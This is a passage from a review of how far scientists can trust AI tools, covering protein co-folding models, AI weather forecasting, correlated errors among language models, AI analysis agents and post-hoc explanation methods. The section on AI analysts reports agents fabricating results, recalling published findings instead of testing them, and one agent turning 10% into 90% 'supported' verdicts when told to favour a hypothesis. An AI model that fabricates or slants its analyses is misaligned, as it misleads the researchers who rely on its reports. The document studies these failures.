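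How much decline in a tool's performance is acceptable depends on its use. A filter for emails from fraudulent publishers can get much worse before anyone is harmed, but a tool that advises doctors can't.

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, says that trustworthiness plausibly implies robustness. A robust tool can still be untrustworthy, though. A classifier that reports "no tumour" for every scan gives perfectly stable outputs on any scanner, but it misses every tumour. Researchers usually want stable performance, which requires the output to change whenever the right answer does.

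### Answers that ought to change

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this with AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding programs. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged side chains on the enzyme help hold it in place. All four programs placed ATP in the right site.

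The team then replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, either with glycine, which has almost no side chain, with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the site, or with residues of roughly opposite size and polarity to the originals. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Change to the site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Where the programs put ATP |
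|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the site |
| Side chains removed | 42% | In the site, in much the same position |
| Site packed with bulky rings | 0% | Entirely in the site (two programs) or shifted but still drawn to it (two programs) |
| Residues replaced with dissimilar ones | 0% | In the site |

Removing the side chains is the weakest of these tests. ATP can still touch the backbone and nothing blocks its way, so a program that leaves it there may be right. Leaving it there after the other two changes is much harder to defend, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Nobody has measured whether ATP binds to the altered enzymes, and the simulations are only approximate, but it is hard to see how ATP could fit into a site full of phenylalanine.

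CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, so the team repeated the tests on another enzyme, MEK1, with an inhibitor that the programs hadn't trained on. Three of the four programs again hardly moved the molecule. The team also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. More than half of those it had originally predicted correctly kept the same pose after each kind of damage. Its confidence scores did little to identify these errors. Among predictions scored above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the molecule in its original place after the damage, compared with 78% for the undamaged proteins.

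A program can also move the molecule too soon. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its site after the first addition, which they describe as the expected response. But in their own simulations, the glucose was still bound 81% of the time after the first addition, and this fell to 6% only after the second. By that standard, Chai-1 reacted too soon, and the other three programs were right to leave the glucose in place after the first addition.

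Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, changed whole proteins instead of binding sites. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in each of 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should do the most harm. They then compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for the altered and original sequences using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or above usually indicating the same fold. With 40% of the residues replaced, single-chain proteins on average still had the same predicted fold. Whether AlphaFold 3 had trained on similar proteins made no visible difference.

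Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 proteins that are known to switch between folds, making changes in the regions responsible for the switch. AlphaFold 3 again mostly predicted the original fold. This is somewhat better evidence of a fault than the main test, because experiments had shown that changes in those regions can alter the fold. But they didn't make any of the altered proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows what shape, if any, each would take.

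This is largely because AlphaFold 3 looks up the sequences of related proteins and uses them as input alongside the sequence in question. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few residues will probably bring up the same relatives, so a large part of the input stays the same. ESMFold, which uses only the single sequence, changed its predictions much sooner, mostly when between 20% and 40% of the residues had been replaced. This doesn't make it the better program, since one that returned a random shape for every sequence would be even more sensitive. ESMFold is also less accurate on ordinary proteins, and nobody has checked the new structures it predicted.

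### Altered sites and new molecules

In the Mac1 test, AlphaFold 3 put about 70% of new molecules in the right pose. This doesn't necessarily conflict with these failures, because the Mac1 team kept the protein fixed and varied the molecule, whereas Masters and colleagues mostly did the opposite. A program that had learned where molecules tend to sit on a certain family of proteins, and which contacts each chemical group usually makes, could do well on Mac1 and still fail to respond when the binding site is wrecked.

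Such a program should do worse on unfamiliar proteins. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large group of cell receptors that many drugs act on. All came from receptor families missing from the model's training data. Boltz predicted the receptors' backbones well, with a median error of 1.25 Å, but only 37% of its top-ranked poses for the bound molecule were within 2.5 Å of the measured one. It often placed molecules in the usual pocket when they actually bind elsewhere on the receptor. This looks like the tendency that Masters and colleagues found, but in unaltered proteins.

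Most of the team works at Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software they recommend for correcting such poses. But the 37% figure comes from a comparison with measured structures and doesn't depend on that software.

Similarity to the training data didn't predict well which poses Boltz got right, and some of its best predictions were for receptors and molecules unlike those it was trained on, so it wasn't simply copying. A newer version, Boltz-2, did better on the same complexes, but most of the improvement was on the 73 that had since been added to its training data.

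A test on new molecules estimates how often a program is right about cases of a certain kind, while altering a site shows what the program's answer depends on. The biologist's enzyme is natural, so her best guide to the program's accuracy is a test on natural proteins about as unfamiliar as hers. The altered-site results shouldn't lower her estimate of that accuracy much. But they remove a reason for extending the estimate to other kinds of case, namely that the program has learned the forces that hold molecules in place. They also count against Zakharova's suggestion that AlphaFold contains something like the real principle of folding.

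If the biologist wanted to know whether her drug would still bind after a mutation in the pocket, the altered-site tests would be the relevant ones, and she would do better to measure binding to the mutant. Both teams made much larger changes than a single mutation, but Feldman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AlphaFold also responded little to small numbers of mutations.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

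Weather forecasters have a similar problem with extremes. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and the same equations apply when a storm breaks a record. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so they may be less reliable for storms stronger than any in those decades.

Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). They removed tropical cyclones of category 3 and above from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, either worldwide or in one ocean basin, and then tested each version on storms of category 5, the strongest. The version trained without strong storms from anywhere could not forecast them, yet it forecast ordinary global weather about as well as a version trained on all the data, so a standard test would have missed the problem. Versions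 that lacked strong storms from only one basin had some success there, apparently because they had learned about such storms from other basins.

The operational record is much more favourable. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was among the best at forecasting storm tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three AI models with Europe's leading physics-based system on 178 tropical cyclones. On a standard score for probability forecasts, the two operational AI models outperformed the physics-based system by more near cyclones than over the whole globe.

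These results don't contradict Sun's. Forecasters use models whose training data include strong storms, which Sun's team deliberately removed. So the operational record supports trust in forecasts of storms like those in the archive. It is weaker evidence for forecasts of storms stronger than any in the archive, because there have been few or none to test on.

Record-breaking weather is a partial test of such cases. Several earlier studies found that physics-based models forecast it better than AI models, but Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI models did better on record-breaking heat over land, in every region and at every lead time they looked at. They attribute the earlier results largely to the use of deterministic forecasts, which give a single value. If 38 °C and a record 44 °C are equally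 likely, a deterministic model trained to keep its average squared error small will forecast 41 °C and miss the record, while a probabilistic model can give the record a 50% chance. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

However, a record high in one place may be an ordinary summer temperature elsewhere. A model that does well on local records may be applying what it learned from hotter places, much as Sun's models applied what they had learned from other oceans. This is useful because most records are local, but it isn't quite the same as forecasting something that has never happened anywhere.

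None of this shows that a model can handle bad measurements, either. To test that, researchers have to change something else. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), for example, adds random noise to a forecast's starting conditions.

### Agreement between methods

The philosophers' notion of robustness goes back to the biologist Richard Levins. Every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, so in 1966 he proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In 1981 William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments, experiments and other ways of detecting or deriving something, and warned that apparently independent methods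 can share a hidden flaw.

Freiesleben and Grote summarise the steps Michael Weisberg (2006) set out for this procedure. Researchers collect a diverse group of models that predict the same thing, look for a structure the models share, and work out what it corresponds to in the world. Climate models that differ in many ways, for example, all include warming by greenhouse gases. Researchers can then claim that, other things being equal, the predicted result will follow wherever the shared structure exists. This procedure is hard to apply to deep networks because it is hard to tell what two of them have in common.

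Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993 that if all the models are false, their agreement may only reflect a false assumption they share. One reply, which Jonah Schupbach developed in 2018, is to ask which rival explanation of the earlier result each new method rules out. For example, the biologist's pocket might appear in a crystal structure only because neighbouring proteins in the crystal pulled it open. If electron microscopy of the enzyme frozen in solution also shows the pocket, that explanation fails, because there is no crystal.

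Agreement with a second co-folding program would rule out much less. It would guard against a bug in the first program, but both programs were trained on the Protein Data Bank, so anything misleading in those structures could cause the same error in both. When Masters and colleagues replaced the residues in CDK2's binding site with dissimilar ones, all four programs they tested still placed ATP there.

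The value of agreement between tools depends on how often they are wrong together. Suppose two tools answer a yes/no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so they agree in 82%. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1/82, or about 1.2%. If instead they are both wrong in 5% of cases, each is wrong alone in another 5%, and both are right in 85%. They then agree in 90% of cases, and the chance that they are wrong when they agree rises to 5/90, or about 5.6%.

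| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Both right | Agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 81% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Err together in 5% of cases | 5% | 85% | 90% | 5.6% |
| Errors always coincide | 10% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the two tools agree every time, but the second adds no evidence. Here the rate of agreement rises as the evidence gets worse, so a high rate isn't reassuring in itself.

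Two tools can be wrong on the same cases without sharing a flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each tool is wrong on 2.5% of easy scans and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of the scans are hard. Each is then wrong on 10% of scans overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on about 3.3% of scans. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 3.8%, three times what it would be if their errors were independent across all scans.

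The research group with 10,000 scans might run two classifiers and ask a radiologist to read only the scans on which they disagree. If the classifiers' errors are independent, she reads 1,800 scans and about 100 errors go undetected. If both classifiers are wrong on 5% of scans, she reads only 1,000, but 500 errors go undetected. The group can check how often the classifiers err together by having her read a random sample of the scans on which they agree.

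### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the best models available are less likely to give independent opinions.

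When a question has several possible answers, agreement between tools should be stronger evidence than on a yes/no question, because two wrong tools can still disagree. This benefit disappears if most errors fall on the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model that was.

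Two measurements concern larger groups:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models acting as judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set.
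- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Even a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With just 17 cases the true rate is uncertain, but it seems that correlations between pairs can understate how often a whole group fails.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the evaluators will count it as a shared error, as nearly happened with the specialists' physics problems. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. It is unlikely to explain the result on Colombian law, where the majority vote scored lower than a single model on the same key.

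The highest correlation between models' errors comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research, probably on different questions. Surprising events make everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends a lot on the questions. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

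A common precaution is to use models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined what this achieves for 15 models judging whether fixed claims were true. They write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With both error rates at 10%, the middle row of the table above corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. Using one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. The formula explains why, since the first term doesn't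 depend on ρ at all. Choosing a more accurate second model may help more than choosing a less similar one.

They also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The evaluator gives both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are probably more dangerous.

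Asking one model the same question many times provides even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers to each of several hard science questions from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. On questions where at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Repetition measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and it may give a wrong answer very consistently.

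### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Analysing data involves many defensible choices, such as which cases to exclude and which variables to adjust for. In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. Such studies take months to organise with human teams, but AI agents can now run the same kind of comparison in hours.

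In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees. Each agent was given a hypothesis and a precise statement of the quantity to estimate, and made the other choices itself. The agents' conclusions conflicted, often on whether the data supported the hypothesis. The conclusions also depended on the prompt. Agents encouraged to search hard for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told the hypothesis was implausible.

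Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened every analysis for validity and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those from agents encouraged to look for support. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the differences but did not remove them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models that had done the analyses, so it may have passed mistakes that it would have made itself. In early trials some agents made up their results, and others recalled the published findings about referees from their training data, so they would agree with the original study without having tested anything.

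*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people. In an earlier study, 73 human teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates varied widely. Alizadeh's team ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the same question. The agents used at least as wide a range of methods as the people did, and their estimates were broadly similar. Most estimates from both groups were compatible with no effect.

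The researchers then told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis. Its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, because the agent had mostly dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A reader who saw only the conclusions would think that 18 of 20 analyses had confirmed the hypothesis, and would need all the estimates to see that the evidence had barely changed.

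The findings on milder prompts are mixed. In Alizadeh's study, giving the agents an anti-immigration researcher's point of view didn't change their verdicts, and Bertran and colleagues found that telling agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in four fields. Until someone explains the difference, readers should probably see the prompt as well as the code, as Bertran and colleagues recommend.

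*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even between runs with identical settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. This is a good way to find out how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. If nearly all reasonable analyses agree, the conclusion is robust in the engineers' sense, with the choice of analysis as the modifier. Researchers still need to state which changes they considered, and their list may be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs didn't fit the categories listed in advance, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

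### What a second laboratory adds

All analyses of a dataset depend on the same sample, however many agents carry them out. If the people who happened to answer a survey were unusual, even careful analyses will all reflect that. A second laboratory that collects its own data can expose the problem. Suppose there is no real effect and the first laboratory got a significant result by luck. With the usual 5% threshold, an independent second sample will give a significant result in the same direction only about 2.5% of the time. The use of new data is a large part of why replication is such a severe test and why so many published findings fail it.

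Separate laboratories usually also differ in their instruments and staff, and sometimes in which theory they favour. But human scientists share errors too, because they read the same textbooks and often buy the same materials. If two toxicology laboratories both use a strain of rat that is insensitive to oestrogen, both will tend to find that bisphenol A is harmless. Schupbach's question about rival explanations therefore applies to human scientists as much as to AI tools. A third laboratory using the same strain would rule out chance more firmly, while one using a different strain would test whether the rats explain the result.

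The errors that an AI agent's replication can detect depend on which parts of the original study it repeats or changes. An agent that reruns the original analysis can catch a coding error, and one that tries other reasonable analyses can show whether the result depended on a particular analytic choice. Whichever model it runs on, an agent needs new data to rule out an unlucky sample and a different questionnaire to rule out a misleading one.

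## Explanations given after the fact

Researchers can seek reasons for an AI tool's output, much as they would ask analysts who disagreed about the same data to explain their conclusions. Software can highlight the part of a scan that most affected a classifier's score, and a language model can write out reasons for its answer. Koskinen objects that nobody can state the criteria an opaque classifier uses, but an accurate explanation would partly state them.

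An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output. A faithful explanation isn't always enough to justify trust, because a model can get the right answers in a way that has little to do with how the world works.

### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It explains one output at a time. Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a high risk score. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each copy, and fits a much simpler model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

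Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the hospital's model and the sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the real record, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation. For a picture, LIME greys out patches instead and reports which patches mattered most.

LIME's simple model is only meant to hold near the case it explains. Suppose the risk score is *x*², where *x* is how many degrees a patient's temperature is above normal. The curve's slope is 2 for a patient with *x* = 1 and −2 for a patient with *x* = −1, so LIME will show that a higher temperature raises the first patient's risk and lowers the second's. Both results are right for those patients, but a doctor who took either as a description of the whole model would be badly wrong. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) explain in *Justifiability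 and AI* that this happens because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

The user also has to choose how quickly the weights π(*z*) fall with distance, and different choices can give different explanations. Because LIME picks the altered copies at random, two runs with the same settings can also give different explanations if there are too few copies.

### Shapley values

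The other best-known method uses a rule from game theory for dividing the results of a joint effort. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. Alice would pay 10 dollars alone, Bob would pay 15 because he has a worse customer rating, and together they pay 20. Alice adds 10 dollars to the bill if she comes first and 5 if she joins Bob, so her share is the average, 7.50. Bob adds 15 or 10, so his share is 12.50.

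With *n* players, the share of player *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of players that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the total for that set. The second bracket is what *i* adds when the members of *S* are already there. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those members come before *i*.

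Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted this rule to machine learning in 2017 and called their method SHAP. The players are a model's input features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are available. The shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, usually its average output. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so SHAP normally estimates the shares from a sample of them.

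Most models can't run with features missing, so the software that produces the explanation has to fill in values for them. There is more than one standard way to do this, and the choice can completely change the explanation.

### Two answers for one output

A hypothetical model for predicting lung cancer takes two features, whether someone has tobacco-stained fingers (*x*₁) and whether they smoke (*x*₂). Each is 1 for yes and −1 for no. In the data, every smoker has stained fingers and nobody else does, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal. Half the people smoke, so each feature averages 0. The model outputs *x*₁ and does not use *x*₂.

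For a smoker, *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 and the output is 1. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in a missing feature with values drawn from everyone in the data, while *conditional* Shapley values use only people who match the smoker on the available features.

| Features available | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
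| **Credit for (*x*₁, *x*₂)** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

The two methods differ in the third row, where only smoking is known. The interventional method still averages over everyone's fingers and gets 0, while the conditional method averages over smokers' fingers, which all have stains, and gets 1. Under the conditional method, either feature is therefore enough by itself, so whichever comes first gets all the credit, and each comes first half the time.

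Both calculations are correct. The credits (1, 0) describe which feature the model uses, and they correctly imply that its output would fall if the smoker scrubbed his fingers. But to get them, the software had to run the model on smokers with clean fingers, who don't exist in the data, and a more complicated model might behave strangely on such cases. The credits (0.5, 0.5) describe which features carry the information, even though the model uses only one of them.

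Neither pair of numbers shows that smoking, rather than stained fingers, causes cancer. A researcher who took (1, 0) as a finding about cancer would wrongly conclude that washing off the stains helps prevent it.

### Tests of faithfulness

Peters lists several checks that developers can run on explanations. They can cover the highlighted part of an image and see whether the score changes, compare explanations from different methods, or add noise to the input and see whether the explanation stays the same. Much of the best-known work on such checks dates from before 2025, and explanations often did poorly on them.

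Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), tested methods for mapping which pixels of an image most influenced a network's output. They erased everything the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, then made the maps again. Some methods produced very different maps, as they should, but others produced maps that looked much the same. Those methods seem mostly to have traced the edges of objects. Cynthia Rudin published a similar example in 2019, in which the map of the evidence that a dog was a Siberian husky looked almost identical to the map of the evidence that it was a flute.

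Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) removed the pixels that each explanation method ranked as most important, retrained the network without them, and measured how much accuracy fell. For several popular methods, accuracy fell no more than when they removed pixels at random.

Explanation methods also disagree. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had encountered such disagreements, and they had no principled way of settling them. Sometimes a disagreement is harmless, as with the two Shapley methods, which are used to answer different questions. But someone looking at two lists of important features usually can't tell whether the lists differ for that reason.

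A dishonest developer can exploit the way these methods work. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk purely by race. LIME and SHAP test a classifier on altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. Slack and colleagues therefore added a detector for such records and had the classifier apply a harmless rule to them. LIME then identified an irrelevant feature instead of race as the basis for the ratings, and SHAP often did too. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have approved a classifier that rated real defendants by race.

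Blair Bilodeau and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their main result covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties: the credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and the credits for a sum of two models equal the sum of the credits for each. If the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, someone who uses only the credits to predict how the output would respond to a small change in a feature may do no better than guessing.

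Two models with one feature each show how this can happen. Both *f*(*x*) = *x* and *f*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² give 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so the feature has to get a credit of 1 in both. Yet raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.88. A patient who wanted to lower the score with a small change in *x* would need to reduce *x* under the first model and increase it under the second.

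The remedy here is fairly simple, because anyone who can run the model can try *x* = 1.1 and see the result. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes the theorems as a reason to design methods for particular questions instead of using one method for everything. That seems right, because the theorems show only that this kind of summary may not contain the answer, not that people can't learn how a model behaves near a given case.

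### Criteria for robust explanations

More recent theoretical work has found further limits. Oh cites proofs by Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025) that finding a small circuit that accounts for a network's behaviour is generally NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. These proofs concern the worst case, so a particular network may be easier.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes criteria for deciding which explanations deserve any trust. Researchers usually have no correct explanation to check an explanation against, so the criteria rely on two kinds of consistency instead.

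*Explanatory method robustness* concerns a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. A case here is an input together with the model's output, so two nearly identical pictures count as different if the model calls one a panda and the other a gibbon. *Explanatory robustness* concerns several methods. If *X*(*z*) and *Y*(*z*) are two methods' explanations of the same case *z*, then

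*d*(*X*(*z*), φ(*Y*(*z*))) < ε,

where φ translates one kind of explanation into the other (for example, Shapley values into a heat map), *d* measures how far apart they are, and ε is the largest acceptable distance. The methods also shouldn't agree on cases that need different explanations, since that would suggest they agree for the wrong reasons. Schuster and Boge want each method to pass alone before anyone compares it with others.

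Several of the older failures break these rules. Some maps barely changed when a network was scrambled, so they gave similar explanations for very different models. The explanations for the husky and the flute were also similar, although the outputs were very different. Schuster and Boge apply the rule about agreement only to methods with the same goal, so the two Shapley methods can disagree without breaking it.

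The criteria work well for rejecting bad explanations, but they are a much weaker reason to accept good ones, because a method that always highlighted a spot ten pixels to the left of the right one would pass every test that examines a single method. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness, and say that researchers still have to find out how strongly passing the tests correlates with being correct. That requires cases where researchers know the right explanation, for instance because they planted a feature and made sure that the model relied on it.

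### Finding errors

Explanations have been most useful for showing that something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed some of its outputs to 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course, and 10 said they trusted it. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a feature the classifier was likely using rose from 12 to 25.

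An explanation can do this without being faithful in every detail, because the students only had to notice that the highlighted patches were not on the animal. Once they suspected that the classifier was relying on snow, anyone could confirm this by testing it on a photo of a husky in snow.

Errors that nobody suspects are harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and another group of colleagues planted misleading clues in training images and tested whether explanations would reveal them. The explanation methods could help users confirm a clue they already suspected, but were unreliable for discovering one, especially if it was something like a slight blur that isn't confined to one part of the image. So explanations only partly make up for the loss of an expert who can say what she looks for.

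Explanations given after the fact also would not help much with the rare tumours that a classifier misses. Each missed tumour is in one of thousands of scans marked "no tumour", and nobody will read the explanations for all of them.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often want more from an explanation than a check on the model. If a network predicts a disease well and the explanation highlights a certain kind of cell, it is tempting to conclude that those cells are involved in the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, however good the network and the explanation are. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

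1. Testing a model's reliability means comparing its outputs with what happens in the world.
2. Testing an explanation's faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model.
3. A claim about how a phenomenon works is a claim about its structure, such as its causes and mechanisms.
4. Two models can give the same outputs while working quite differently inside, so a model can predict a phenomenon without sharing its structure.
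5. Neither test compares the model's structure with the phenomenon's, so both can come out perfectly when the two structures differ.
6. A reliable model with a faithful explanation therefore doesn't, without further evidence, justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

For example, the model that uses stained fingers to predict cancer is perfectly accurate on its data, and the credits (1, 0) describe it faithfully, but the inference from the model to the causes of cancer fails.

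Oh and Jin work through three cases, the first of which is real. Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. DeGrave's team confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the outputs far more than swapping random patches did. The positive and negative images had come from different places, so the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps had been faithful throughout, but they highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so recognizing that the markers were the mistake required knowing what radiologists examine.

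In the second case, more testing doesn't help. Suppose sick patients tend to lie differently during an X-ray, and that this holds at every hospital where anyone can test the network. A network that relies on posture will then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of the disease, so no accuracy figure can distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture. They could create one by editing an image, or look for a ward where staff put every patient in the same position. But they would think to do this only if they already suspected that posture was the problem.

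The third case is a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Another model could do the same with different internal workings, and a scientist with only test results and a faithful explanation couldn't tell which of the two she had. If she happened to have the one whose structure matched the phenomenon's, her belief about that structure would be true by luck.

The last step of Oh and Jin's argument needs another premise, that reliable models often work quite differently from the phenomena they predict. Without it, the step rests on their claim that credentials a scientist would have even if her belief were false can't justify it when it is true. By that standard, a positive biopsy would never justify a diagnosis, since biopsies are sometimes wrong. Fallible evidence can justify a belief if it is usually accurate. Oh and Jin accept the extra premise, following the philosopher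 Emily Sullivan, and there is good evidence for it in at least some fields. AlphaFold 3, for instance, often predicts where molecules bind, but it also leaves ATP in a binding site that researchers have packed with bulky rings. With that premise added, their conclusion looks secure.

Oh and Jin argue that building known causes into the model doesn't avoid the problem. A faithful explanation would then have to describe the real structure, but that structure would come from the person who built the model and not from the explanation. They add that this approach determines only the parts of the model that the builder specified. For example, a builder who makes a diagnosis depend on the lungs hasn't settled how the network gets from the lungs to the diagnosis.

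### Hypotheses to test

Two years earlier Oh had defended post-hoc explanations as a source of scientific knowledge. He argued that scientists often learn from simplified models, such as ones that ignore friction, so an approximate explanation can also be useful if people know roughly where it fails. He called this "bounded factivity". The explanation also has to suggest something that researchers can test independently of it.

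His main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on stained sections of human pancreas. Most accounts of the disease focus on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters where insulin is made. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from islets to fat cells and found that, after allowing for age, sex and body mass, it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes than in people without.

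That result is based on the measured distances, so it would hold even if the explanation that prompted it had been unfaithful. But it shows only an association. Fat cells might damage the islets, as the team suggests, or the disease might change the tissue around them. Similarly, nerve tissue might predict diabetes well because diabetes damages nerves.

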